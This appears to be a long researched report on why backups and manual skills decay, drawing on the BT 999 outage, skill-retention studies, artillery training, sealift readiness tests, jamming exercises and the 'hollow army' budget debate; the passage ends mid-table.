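| 07:25 | BT decides to move all calls to the backup platform |
| 07:31 | Staff attempt the switch |
| 07:46 | Staff realise that it has failed |
| 08:01 | BT emails the emergency services |
| 08:37 | Landline calls reach the backup platform |
| 08:50 | Mobile calls reach it too |
| 14:52 | BT starts moving emergency calls back to the main system |
| 16:56 | All emergency calls are on the main system again |

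A configuration error in a file on a server caused the failure, according to *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. No alarm showed which cluster was at fault, so BT's engineers could not isolate it and carry on with the other two, and they decided to move everything to the backup.

The first attempt failed because of human error. The instructions were poorly documented and the team was unfamiliar with them. The backup platform was ready to take calls, but staff had not completed the complicated procedure for sending calls to it. While trying to restore service, they also put the faulty one of the three main clusters back into operation. Until then only some calls had failed, but for the next 79 minutes, by the government's count, nobody in the country could get through to 999.

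BT first contacted the emergency services 97 minutes after the trouble began. By then their control rooms had spent an hour ringing back people whose calls had cut off, and had then seen the number of calls drop sharply without knowing why. The government had no national message ready. Some services told people to call 101 for the police or 111 for medical help, but those numbers do not serve that purpose in Northern Ireland, and the fire service and coastguard had no alternative number. HM Coastguard nevertheless reported minimal disruption, which it attributed to its contingency plans.

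Once the backup platform was running, the service ran in degraded mode for eight hours. The platform did not pass on the caller's location, so staff had to ask for it, which made each call longer. People who had failed to get through earlier were also trying again. Ofcom found that the platform struggled with demand and that BT should have given it more capacity. Deaf and speech-impaired people who relied on BT's text relay service could not make any calls, even to friends or family.

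Days after the outage, BT provisionally put the number of failed calls at 11,470. The government's review counted 9,641 callers, and Ofcom later counted nearly 14,000 failed attempts by 12,392 callers. Ofcom's figures are probably the best, since they came from a year-long investigation and separate callers from repeated attempts.

The emergency services have not confirmed any serious harm. BT rang back the callers it had identified, but it could not reach 253 of them and passed their details to the police, so some harm may have gone unrecorded.

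Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million, reduced by 30% from £25 million because BT admitted liability and settled. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) concluded that BT had lacked clearly defined and tested procedures for dealing with such a failure. BT has since simplified the switch to its backup platform and improved the platform itself. The government's review found that BT and the emergency services tested their plans regularly but often separately, which would not reveal whether a failure at BT left a control room without information.

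Calculations of how much a backup helps usually assume that staff can detect the failure and switch over. BT had three clusters and a backup, and any one could fail without stopping the service, but all depended on the same staff and the same unclear instructions.

### Officers, cars and radios still worked

Without dispatch software during the American outages, dispatchers could still send officers to an address with a sentence over the radio, and the officers could drive there, look at what was happening and decide what to do. These cases are good evidence that staff can coordinate a human police force by hand for days or weeks, at least with working radios and extra help.

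Paper dispatching during computer failures is much weaker evidence about how an automated police force would cope. If the control software for a city's drones failed, a dispatcher could not send them by reading out an address. She would need enough cars and practised officers nearby to send instead.

Dispatchers working on paper still depend on working equipment, such as radios. In 2024, a ransomware attack in Kansas cut off all radio communication among a public safety agency's first responders, according to MS-ISAC and the alliance. The outage lasted through the day, until the agency deployed a mobile radio system that the state kept as a backup.

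## How manual skills fade when machines do the work

Emergency dispatchers can go back to paper after years of using software because the job is mostly writing things down and talking on the radio. Aiming a howitzer by hand is harder to relearn. A gunner who has relied on a digital sight for three years may remember that the manual method uses a telescope and a quadrant, but not the order of the steps. Psychologists call this **skill decay**, the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice.

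### How fast people forget

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known estimate of skill loss in 1998, in a meta-analysis that pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Researchers had tested people after training and again after a period without practice. Arthur and colleagues gave the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If a group loses one standard deviation, its average member performs like someone at the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

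Skill fell by an average of 0.95 standard deviations, with accuracy falling by 1.02 and speed by 0.33. The tasks included typing, a simulated moon landing and mazes, as well as purely mental exercises such as memorising nonsense syllables.

These figures provide little evidence about long gaps. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), half of the results came from gaps of a week or less. The loss after more than a year is based on three results, and Tatel gives it as 1.40 in one passage and 1.27 in another. The losses also did not grow steadily with time. People lost about as much in one to seven days as in six to twelve months.

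Tatel therefore ran a larger meta-analysis, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, and included only tasks that involve physical movement. For accuracy, it gives a simple rule:

loss in standard deviations ≈ 0.25 + 0.08 × months without practice

| Time without practice | Loss of accuracy | Loss of speed | Average person's accuracy, compared with the newly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 | 0.33 | 32nd percentile |
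| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.52 | 24th percentile |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 0.90 | 12th percentile |
| 24 months | 2.12 | 1.66 | 2nd percentile |

The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

The two-year figures are the least certain, because only 14 of the 493 gaps Tatel found were longer than a year. Time also explained only about 14% of the variation in the accuracy results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a 2010 meta-analysis of workplace training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time. So it is hard to predict how much a particular crew has forgotten without knowing the task.

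### Which army tasks fade fastest

The US Army studied how soldiers' skills fade in the early 1980s. *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) describes how researchers trained 145 howitzer crewmen in California on 22 tasks until each man had done every task without a mistake. They then retested groups of them after two, five and seven months. A soldier passed only if he got every step right.

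| Task | Passed after 2 months | After 5 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the powder charge | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Take apart the breech | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Set up the collimator, an aiming reference | 95% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose the ammunition | 63% | 9% | 30% |
| Sight on a target with the telescope | 35% | 18% | 36% |
| Align the telescope with the barrel | 19% | 20% | 46% |

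The soldiers did badly on the sighting tasks, which a crew relies on when its digital sights fail. Only about one in ten could align the telescope before the training, although this was part of their job.

After five months, only 9% of soldiers passed the test on choosing ammunition, but the average soldier still got 69% of the steps right. Soldiers did better on most tasks at seven months than at five. The researchers suspected that earlier tests and practice in the unit had refreshed the soldiers' memories.

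The soldiers also repeated about half of the tasks until they had done them correctly three times, but neither this repetition nor their aptitude scores made a consistent difference later.

The same project had tested infantrymen and mechanics in earlier years. Two months after training, no infantryman could name the vehicles in an identification test, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. They still did some physical tasks well. The mechanics had slowed down after two months, but they made less than one error per task because they worked from a technical manual.

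*Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training* (Sayala, Carey and Stoloff, 2010) reports that skills fade faster for tasks with many steps, a lot of facts to recall and strict time limits, and that memory aids slow the loss. Sayala, Carey and Stoloff also asked panels of experienced US Navy instructors to rate about 100 skills. The panels considered every skill that sailors used less than once a year very likely to fade within six months, but nobody tested the sailors to check.

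Calculating artillery fire by hand has most of these weaknesses. A printed form can remind the team of the order of the steps, but it cannot make the team fast.

### Pilots and doctors who work beside automation

Pilots and doctors still get some practice when a machine takes over part of their job. *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills* (Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1978 review which found that pilots quickly forget procedures such as starting the engines if they have no checklist, but that their ability to manoeuvre the aircraft barely declines over long periods.

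Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing instrument failures. The sample was small, and the experiment could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost because it had no earlier scores for them.

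The best-known recent evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which introduced AI software in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations that doctors did without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

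According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the share of patients found to have cancer did not differ significantly.

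Zhou's main objection is that the two groups of patients may have differed. They did differ in sex, with 62% women before and 55% after, but adenomas are more common in men, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. Doctors may also have withdrawn the instrument faster, but the study did not report whether they did. It is also unclear whether the patients examined without the software were chosen at random. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as evidence that doctors learn from the software and do not lose skill.

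The Polish result is plausible but needs a prospective trial to confirm it. If it is right, a doctor can get worse at working without the software while still doing the job every week. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when the software was on, which might explain the decline. Soldiers who watch for a machine's alerts may also lose the habit of searching, but these studies did not test soldiers.

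### The artillery school changes its mind

The US Army's artillery school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, began teaching less manual gunnery around 2009 because its software, AFATDS, had made firing much faster and had improved so much that the school considered it effective in all situations. Russian electronic warfare in Ukraine and cyberattacks on civilian firms then "woke some people up", as Colonel Samuel Saine put it in *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019). By mid-2019 the school had put manual methods back into all its courses, for everyone from recruits to colonels about to take command.

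New fire control specialists now learn maps, charts and the underlying mathematics before they use the software. Gun crew recruits learn less about manual methods, because the Army treats aiming the gun by hand as a sergeant's task and only some instructors demonstrate it.

In his officer's thesis, *How Does a Modern Field Artillery Cannon Battalion Operate*, Leinberger (2017) compared the school's advice with reports from training exercises and the war in eastern Ukraine. He found that American units could often work out positions and firing data by hand, but had no way to send them to the guns if the radios failed. The school recommended field wire, but the units' approved equipment lists did not include it. When digital systems broke down in training, units depended on visiting technicians to fix them.

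Leinberger's ratings are one officer's judgement. For several of the requirements he examined, he had no reports about Ukrainian artillery and inferred the problems from what had happened to other Ukrainian units.

In *Do the U.S. Field Artillery's Current Doctrine, Training, and Leadership/Education Domains*, Blackman (2020) reports that many units struggled when a digital system stopped working. He saw this while coaching visiting units at an Army training centre, after a career on a howitzer designed without digital equipment. He also found that the Army had no agreed definition of degraded operations and no standard level of proficiency in them, although Sheftick had reported stricter standards for manual gunnery a year earlier.

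Besides automation, Blackman blames two decades of war against insurgents, when many artillery units did other jobs and lost their core skills. The restored courses could not yet have fixed this when he wrote, because most soldiers in the units had trained before the change.

### Sextants and compasses

The US Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators in 2011 and to Naval Academy students in 2015. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, never stopped teaching it, even though ships had GPS, because its students need it to pass their Coast Guard licence exam.

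In 2018 the Army stopped requiring recruits to pass land navigation with a map and compass to graduate from basic training, though it still taught the subject. The same change removed the hand-grenade test, which Major General Malcolm Frost, who was in charge of initial training, said was taking far too much time. But that year the Army also began to extend infantry training from 14 weeks to 22, partly to give infantry recruits more land navigation.

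### When the teachers leave too

People who once learned a skill usually relearn it quickly. In an early experiment that Tatel describes, a researcher named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then needed only 11 days of retraining. Other early experimenters also relearned faster than they had first learned. A refresher course therefore works for people who once had the skill, but not for recruits who never learned it.

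The number of such recruits grows every year after a school stops teaching. Suppose everyone in an army knows a manual method, 15% of the soldiers leave each year, and their replacements never learn it. After *t* years, the share who know it is:

share who know the method = 0.85^*t*

In an illustrative case, after a school stops teaching a skill, the share of a unit's soldiers who know it falls to 44% after five years and 20% after ten. If the school then starts teaching it again, but only to newcomers, the share rises to 32% after one year and 64% after five. The unit can recover faster by also training the soldiers it already has, but it needs someone to teach them.

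The next teachers may not know the method either. A soldier who joined the artillery in 2010 could have been a staff sergeant by 2019, in charge of training others in methods the school had barely taught him. The school could still draw on people like Staff Sergeant Rodrick Stone, an instructor who had joined before there were digital systems. If it had waited another ten years, most of those instructors would probably have retired.

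Equipment and manuals disappear too. A crew without field wire cannot practise laying it, and an officer who doesn't practise has little reason to order more. Leinberger searched current and older artillery manuals and found no instructions for observers on how to report a target when the radios are down. To recover a lost method, an army may have to write the instructions, order the equipment and train instructors before the first refresher course. That could take years, though the course itself might take days.

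### What an hour of practice costs

The argument against more manual training is that units have limited time, and hours spent on charts take away from practice on the digital systems they use every day. Digital skills fade as well. Goodwin and colleagues tested 54 infantry captains on FBCB2, a system that shows where friendly and enemy forces are. The captains did 72% of the tasks correctly right after a two-day course, and 62% eight weeks later without any practice. They were still good at sending simple messages but much worse at creating a route.

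A rough comparison shows when the manual hour is worth it. Let *q* be the chance that the digital system is down when the unit has to fire. Let *m* be the improvement from one more hour of manual practice, and *d* the improvement from one more hour on the digital system. The manual hour is worth more if:

*q* × *m* > (1 − *q*) × *d*

If the system fails 10% of the time, an hour of manual practice is a better use of time than an hour on the digital system only if it brings more than nine times as much improvement. This can happen when a crew has forgotten the manual method, because the first few hours bring back a lot, while the hundredth hour on a familiar system adds little. If an enemy can jam the system half the time, manual practice is as useful as digital practice when it brings the same improvement. This assumes that a missed shot does the same harm whether or not the system is working.

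The artillery school's 2017 training strategy, which Leinberger quotes, allotted 80% of targeting practice time to digital precision equipment, 10% to digital equipment with some functions lost, and 10% to fully manual backups. Saine and Staff Sergeant Chad Payne, an instructor, also argue that learning the manual method helps soldiers understand what the software does. If so, manual practice takes less away from digital training than it seems to. But they were defending a change their own school had made, and Sheftick's article includes no test scores.

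### How much practice is enough

As a starting point, Tatel's rule implies that people would need to practise about every three months to keep the average loss of accuracy below half a standard deviation, since (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 3. That interval is far too long for aligning a howitzer's telescope, which only 19% of the soldiers could do after two months, and shorter than necessary for taking apart the breech.

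It is therefore better to set the interval task by task. Rose and colleagues built a questionnaire about a task's steps, facts and memory aids that predicts how many soldiers will still be able to do the task up to a year later. Its predictions correlated at about 0.9 with the results. The researchers developed the questionnaire partly with data from the same project, so it might predict less accurately for new tasks.

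The questionnaire would let a commander spend the 10% of manual time on the tasks soldiers forget fastest, and give them printed instructions for long procedures that do not need to be done quickly. Tests may also provide some of the practice. In the howitzer study, 46% of the soldiers could align the telescope after seven months, compared with 19% after two. If the earlier tests caused that rise, a short test every two months would be an easy way to keep the skill.

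## How to test whether a rarely used backup works

Regular tests keep gunners in practice and show which crews and equipment no longer work. A patrol car in daily use needs no such test, because the officer notices when it won't start. But a spare car with a flat battery looks the same as a working one until someone tries to start it. The flat battery is a **dormant failure**, a fault in a backup that goes unnoticed until someone tests or needs the backup.

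### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose faults arise in a backup at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and its owner tests it every *T* years and repairs whatever the test reveals. If faults are rare, the chance that one arises between two tests is about λ*T*. It may arise just after one test or just before the next, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The backup is therefore down for about this share of the time:

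share of time down ≈ λ*T* ÷ 2

This runs too high for long intervals, because it also counts new faults in a backup that has already failed. The exact formula is:

share of time down = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) ÷ λ*T*

For a backup that develops one fault every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), the two formulas give:

| Time between tests | Approximate share of time down | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 0.4% |
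| 1 year | 5% | 4.8% |
| 5 years | 25% | 21% |
| 10 years | 50% | 37% |

One fault a decade sounds reliable, but with a test only every five years the backup is dead about one day in five.

People forget skills much faster than engines break. In the howitzer study, every soldier could align the telescope at the end of training, but only 19% could do it two months later. If they forgot at a steady rate, λ was about 10 a year. At that rate, a gunner tested and retrained every month would still be unable to do the task about a third of the time. Repeated practice probably slows the forgetting, so that share may be lower, but a yearly test that suits an engine is much too rare for a skill like this one.

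If each test also puts the backup out of service for τ (tau) years, the share of time it is down rises by τ ÷ *T*. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2τ ÷ λ). For a four-day test and λ = 0.1, the best interval is about five and a half months. Running the same test every week would put the backup out of service more than half the time.

The formulas assume that the test reveals every fault, which a quick check rarely does. Suppose starting an engine once a year reveals 70% of its faults, and the other 30% show up only at full power, which the owner tries every ten years. With λ = 0.1, the engine is down about 17% of the time, compared with 5% if the yearly check revealed every fault. A test should also include the switch from the main system. In 2023, BT's backup platform for 999 calls was working, but the staff's first attempt to move calls onto it failed.

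### How many successes prove a backup reliable

If a backup works with probability *R* each time, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is *R*^*n*. A tester who wants confidence *C* that the reliability is at least *R* needs enough successes that a worse backup would have been unlikely to produce them. That requires *R*^*n* to be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

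To show with 90% confidence that a backup is at least 90% reliable, a tester needs 22 tests without a failure, because ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) = 21.9. If one test fails, the tester needs 38 tests in total, with no other failures.

| Reliability to show, with 90% confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 45 |
| 99% | 230 |

One successful demonstration shows, at the same confidence, only that the backup works at least 10% of the time.

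A unit that holds one exercise a year would need 22 years to complete 22 tests, and most of its people would have left by then. Commanders therefore have to test many similar units and pool the results, which works only if the units fail independently. If 22 drone crews all fly successfully on the same mild day, commanders still don't know whether the crews could fly in the kind of cold that grounded whole fleets in Ukraine last winter. They need to vary the conditions as well as the crews.

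### The 2019 sealift test

One of the few large tests of a military backup with published results involved cargo ships. The United States keeps a reserve fleet to carry tanks and other equipment overseas at the start of a war, before the military has hired enough commercial ships. The ships usually sit in port with skeleton crews. They aren't a backup for robots, but as with any rarely used backup, the question is whether they will work when needed.

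Mercogliano (2019), in *Turbo Activation*, a maritime historian's analysis, describes what happened when US Transportation Command tested the fleet in an exercise called Turbo Activation 19-Plus. On 16 September 2019 the command ordered 28 ships to get ready for sea within 120 hours. It added three ships two days later and two more on 21 September, for a total of 33. The command's after-action report then scored the fleet at three stages:

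| Stage | Ships that passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for tasking when the orders came | 39 of 61 | 63.9% |
| Ready for sea on time | 27 of 33 | 81.8% |
| No serious defect once at sea | 21 of 27 | 77.8% |

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.639 × 0.818 × 0.778 = 40.7%, which the command called the cumulative fleet success rate. The command's goal was 85%. Commanders could count on little more than 4.2 million of the fleet's 10.5 million square feet of cargo space.

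Before the exercise began, mechanical problems had ruled out the 22 ships that were not ready for tasking. Of the six activated ships that missed the deadline, a tropical storm in Texas delayed two, and another could not get under a bridge in Port Arthur. The Fisher lost two days to a faulty voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box. The Gilliland lost a few hours to a valve problem, and the Capella needed an extra Coast Guard inspection after a cabin fire.

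The problems at sea were more worrying because they affected the fleet's best ships. Four of the activated ships were of its newest and largest type, which can carry about 350,000 square feet of cargo and was designed to sail at 24 knots. None of the four completed its speed run. Sheared bolts on a turbocharger held the Fisher to 18 knots, and overheating cooling water held the Benavidez to 16.4. At that speed, a ship on a 4,000-mile voyage arrives more than three days later than it would at 24 knots. The Mendonca had trouble sharing the load between two main engines, which cast doubt on whether it could cross an ocean. A crew that only started the engines at the pier would probably have missed these faults.

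### Whether multiplying the rates is fair

Multiplying the rates is correct if each one counts only ships that passed the previous stage. If the defect rate had also covered ships that missed the deadline, the Fisher would have counted against the fleet twice. Mercogliano mentions nine ships with defects that could have affected their performance, three more than the 77.8% rate implies. The two figures agree if three of the nine had already missed the deadline, as the Fisher had.

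The result also depends on the 33 activated ships being typical of the 39 that were ready. If all 33 came from those 39, six ready ships went untested. The fleet's score would have been 27 of 61 (44%) if all six had passed and 21 of 61 (34%) if all six had failed, so 40.7% is a reasonable estimate for that month.

It is easier to argue about what the command counted as a failure. A ship that sails a few hours late, or at 18 knots, still delivers its cargo. Only three ships had defects at sea that put them in one of the two lowest readiness categories, and one of those was the Fisher. The score can be recalculated on more generous rules:

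| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The command's own rule | 40.7% |
| Excuse the three ships held up by the storm and the bridge | 45% |
| Count only the most serious defects at sea | 48% |
| Both changes | 54% |

All of these scores are far below 85%. Even if every activated ship had left on time and sailed without a defect, the score would have been 63.9%, because 22 ships could not take part. To reach 85% overall, the fleet would need a pass rate of nearly 95% at each stage. Excusing the storm is also questionable, because a war may start in bad weather.

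In other ways the test was easier than a war. The activated ships had 333 sailors on board and needed 683 more, who were found without serious trouble. But the unions had advertised the jobs as ten-day voyages, and sailors might be less willing to leave for months. At the same average crew size, activating all 61 ships would take nearly 1,900 people. Sixteen of the ships ran on steam, and Mercogliano expected the number of experienced steam engineers to fall sharply as commercial shipping retired its last steamships. No warships took part in the convoy practice, because the Navy had already told the cargo fleet not to expect escorts.

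The fleet has also changed since that score. By February 2025 the Navy had extended the service lives of only 6 of the 31 ships it had planned to keep longer and bought 7 of an estimated 26 used replacements, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). Reed (2026) told senators in *Statement of General Randall Reed* that fourteen ships left the reserve during the 2025 and 2026 financial years. Only another large activation would show whether the present fleet would do better.

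### Reported readiness and tested readiness

Six months before the exercise, officials showed Congress a chart on which 13 of the 61 ships were not mission capable, which implied that 79% of the fleet was available. When the orders came in September, the figure was 64%, and after the ships went to sea it was 41%. Some ships may have broken down in between, but a Pentagon audit suggests that the reports were also unreliable.

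The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) covered 15 ships run by the Military Sealift Command. For the 2017 and 2018 financial years, auditors compared inspection reports with the status the command had entered in a readiness database, and concluded that it had misreported all 15 ships. On 32 occasions, inspectors had found defects that, by the auditors' reading of the command's manual, required the most serious kind of fault report. In 28 of those cases, the contractors who operated the ships had not filed one. One ship, the Benavidez, was listed as available for 43 days after an inspection had found major defects.

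Transportation Command objected that a "major" finding did not automatically make a ship unfit to sail, and that the auditors had misunderstood complicated engines. The count of 28 does depend on treating every major finding as disabling. But the command never produced the technical assessment it said had cleared the Benavidez to sail with sheared turbocharger bolts. The same kind of fault then slowed the Fisher in the 2019 exercise, which gave the auditors some support.

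The contractors had a reason to report good news, since their record affects their chances of winning the next contract. That can't explain all the errors, because three ships were available more often than the database showed. In September 2018 a contractor reported main engine problems on the Brittin, but the command failed to change the ship's status. Nobody was comparing the inspection reports, the fault reports and the database with one another. Having someone outside the ship compare them every month could therefore fix much of the problem.

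The Maritime Administration, the civilian agency that ran the other ships, defined readiness differently. One of its ships stayed listed as available for 99 days with a fault that would have made it unavailable by the sealift command's standard.

In 2003 the head of the Maritime Administration said that 40 reserve ships used in the Iraq war had achieved 98% operational reliability, according to MarineLink. Definitions may explain that figure too, since it probably describes ships already in service, whereas the 2019 score covers every ship in the fleet, including those that could not leave port.

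### Announced and unannounced tests

A unit that knows the date of a test can charge batteries, borrow parts and put its best people on duty. Suppose 20% of a unit's crews are unfit on an ordinary day, and two weeks' notice lets the commander get three-quarters of those crews fit. An announced test would show 95% of crews fit, and a surprise test 80%. Both results would be accurate, but only the surprise test would indicate how many crews would be fit in a surprise attack.

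A test should give a unit only as much notice as it can expect in a real emergency. The Pentagon orders Turbo Activations without notice but gives the ships days to get ready, which is reasonable for a fleet that would have some time before a war overseas. A border post may get no warning. At Nahal Oz, an unannounced drill on a holiday Saturday would have shown how few soldiers were ready to defend the base.

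Scripted exercises are still useful for teaching, because instructors can stop, explain and repeat a step, and they are cheaper and safer. But a script can remove the part that people find hardest. In a common shortcut that American planners call "white carding", an umpire tells a unit that the enemy is jamming its radios, and the unit switches to its backup. In a real fight, the soldiers would have to work out for themselves why their radios had stopped working.

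### Exercises under jamming

The US Army jams visiting brigades with real equipment at the National Training Center in California. A resident regiment plays the enemy, using everything from backpack jammers to copies of powerful Russian systems. Its officers told Breaking Defense (*‘California jammin’*, 2026) that they can't cut off a brigade's communications completely. Units that lose their main network can usually switch to another method, sometimes the third or fourth on their list.

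Brigades perform worse once they have switched to backup communications. Instead of a digital map that shows friendly and enemy forces almost live, commanders have crackling radio calls or short text messages. Decisions take longer, and parts of the brigade attack separately, so the resident regiment can destroy them one at a time. Captain Jake Thomas, who runs the regiment's information warfare section, blamed "an over-reliance on technology". On this account, the backup communications mostly work, but the brigade fails to fight as one force while using them.

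The same regiment has the Army's digital systems but also constantly sends information over its backup networks, so its officers lose little time when a system fails. Its junior commanders decide when to switch, without waiting for signals specialists. They also get far more practice, with eight to ten simulated battles a year. It would be impractical to give every brigade in the Army that much.

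The regiment has also played fake orders in visiting commanders' voices, generated with AI from recordings of their speeches. Voice radio is a common fallback, and soldiers who use it need a code word or some other way to check who is speaking, because a familiar voice can be faked.

The officers' account is good evidence about typical weaknesses, because they have watched many brigades. It is weaker evidence about how common those weaknesses are, because they gave no count of the units that kept control of their forces and were describing their own success.

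The 4th Infantry Division faced jamming on a larger scale in Colorado in May 2026, during Ivy Mass, an exercise that tested a new command network. The organisers used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 teams of hackers, and they carried out every attack for real instead of white-carding it, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*. The opposing force did best when it weakened the signal without cutting it off, because the soldiers thought their equipment was faulty and spent their time troubleshooting it. They had gear that could detect jamming, but at first they did not think to use it.

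Partial jamming is thus the opposite of a dormant failure. The backup may work, but soldiers don't switch to it because they haven't recognised that an enemy is disrupting the main system. A fixed rule, such as switching after two missed radio checks, as on the sample card for an Army division, avoids this problem because it applies whatever the cause. The Army also wants the new network's software to warn soldiers when they are being jammed. That may be quicker, but the warning would depend on the network under attack.

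Domestic restrictions prevented the organisers from jamming GPS, so they used devices that imitated the effect. They disrupted some other links without transmitting anything, using a small box that engineers plug into a vehicle's communications cable. Feeney (2026) writes in *Emulating the invisible threat* that such workarounds help because units otherwise need to coordinate with local and federal agencies to avoid disrupting civilian services. Most units therefore rarely face jamming at their home bases.

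Reports from soldiers about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass, according to a team leader at the Army centre that developed the box. This means the soldiers got much more practice, but not necessarily that they got better at it, because the organisers also created much more interference and the Army did not publish how often the soldiers failed. Calculating a success rate would require counts of both successes and failures, ideally for units that had trained with jamming and units that had not.

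### Why many results are secret

An enemy can learn from a published test result when a force is weak and what to attack. Publishing the result can also undermine deterrence. General Reed described the reserve ships as a "credible sealift deterrent", and a score of 40.7% makes them less credible. The Pentagon classified the inspector general's 2020 audit as secret until 2045 and released a version with the readiness target blacked out. Three weeks earlier, Mercogliano had published an article that included Transportation Command's goal of 85%, probably the same number.

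The Navy's submarines are the reverse case, with a public goal and a secret result. The Navy wants 80% of its attack submarines available for operations by 2027. In July 2026 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, issued a classified report on the fleet. Its public version omits how many submarines are available because the Pentagon considered such information classified or sensitive.

Secrecy can harm the backup itself, because officials can use it to hide embarrassing results as well as ones that are dangerous to reveal, and outsiders can't tell which they are hiding. Publishing the sealift scores let Mercogliano and others check the arithmetic and question the crewing. A force can wait some months and then publish the method, the number of units tested and the overall pass rate. If it withholds which units failed and why, it still protects most of what an enemy would want to know.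 Secret results can also be checked independently. GAO answers to Congress, not the Pentagon, and its classified report covered the submarine figures that the public version leaves out.

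## Why peacetime budgets starve backups

A test can show that a backup is broken, but repairing it still takes money. The American reserve fleet of cargo ships scored 40.7% in its 2019 test against a goal of 85%. Two years later, according to Mercogliano, the fleet had shrunk from 61 ships to 54, and the remaining ships were still ageing.

### Why cuts look free

A backup produces no visible benefit in a normal year. If an army stops paying for spare radios or manual gunnery practice, the next year looks much the same, except that the army has more money for other things. The damage is a dormant failure, meaning one that stays hidden until a test or an emergency.

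An official who cuts a backup will also probably leave office having saved money and seen no harm. If the main system has a 2% chance of failing badly in any year, it has about a 92% chance (0.98^4) of getting through a four-year term without such a failure, and about an 82% chance of getting through ten years.

Training and repairs are also easy to cut quickly. An army that has to save money this year can cancel an exercise or postpone an overhaul next week. If it cancels a weapons contract, it usually owes the manufacturer compensation, and closing a base can take years and eliminate local jobs.

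American budgets only partly support this last argument. Congress substantially cut operations and maintenance, the account that pays for training and repairs, for the 1980 financial year. *A “Hollow Army” Reappraised* (Jones, 2012), a study for the US Army War College, reports that one House subcommittee had long considered the account full of waste. But *A Historical Perspective on “Hollow Forces”* (Congressional Research Service, 2012) reports that whenever defence budgets shrank from the 1950s through the 1990s, money for buying weapons fell more steeply than the total. In the 1990s the Pentagon repeatedly added money to operations and maintenance, and froze weapons purchases at just under $45 billion a year from 1994 to 1998.

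A backup can be underfunded even when the operations account is large, because it is only a small part of that account. A Pentagon task force noted in 1994 that commanders could choose whether to spend the money on buildings or training days, and it urged the Pentagon to track such choices more closely. Most of the account may go to units that deploy every year, leaving little for ships in port or for gunners practising with paper charts.

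### The "hollow army"

**Hollowing** means keeping a unit on paper while its people, training, parts or maintenance run short. The phrase "hollow army" comes from a congressional hearing on 29 May 1980. Representative Sonny Montgomery had just visited Fort Hood in Texas, where tank companies had 12 tanks instead of 17. General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff, confirmed this and said "we have a hollow Army". He said units in Europe, Panama and Korea were at full strength, but combat forces in the United States were about 17,000 soldiers short, and some companies and platoons had nobody in them.

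The hollow units were mostly the reserve for a war in Europe. NATO planned for the troops already there to hold a defensive line until reinforcements came from the United States. The Army had kept its front line full at the expense of the forces meant to reinforce it.

Other evidence supports Meyer's description. By 1979 six of the ten Army divisions in the United States were not ready for combat, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one fighter wing failed a mobilisation test because only 23 of its 66 F-15s were fit for missions. Personnel problems were probably a bigger cause than a lack of maintenance money, since the operations account kept growing relative to the size of the force after the Vietnam War. The draft had ended in 1973, base pay had lost almost 20% of its value by 1980, and the Army missed its 1979 recruiting goal by 15,000.

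Jones argues that the phrase was used against President Jimmy Carter in an election year, although Carter's last budgets raised defence spending faster than inflation. He traces the shortage to earlier decisions. Under President Gerald Ford, the Army had added three active divisions without adding people. Meyer's predecessor, General Bernard Rogers, had then sent extra soldiers to Europe, knowing that units at home would run short. Jones also cites the Congressional Budget Office, which concluded in 1994 that the "hollow force" argument rested largely on anecdotes and press sensationalism.

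These are good objections to blaming Carter, but they do not show that Meyer was wrong about the Army. An army without enough soldiers to fill its divisions is hollow, whoever created the divisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Army could have kept fewer divisions at full strength, though its war plans called for a certain number of units.

Since then, people have used the phrase for several different problems:

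| Source | What makes a force hollow |
|---|---|
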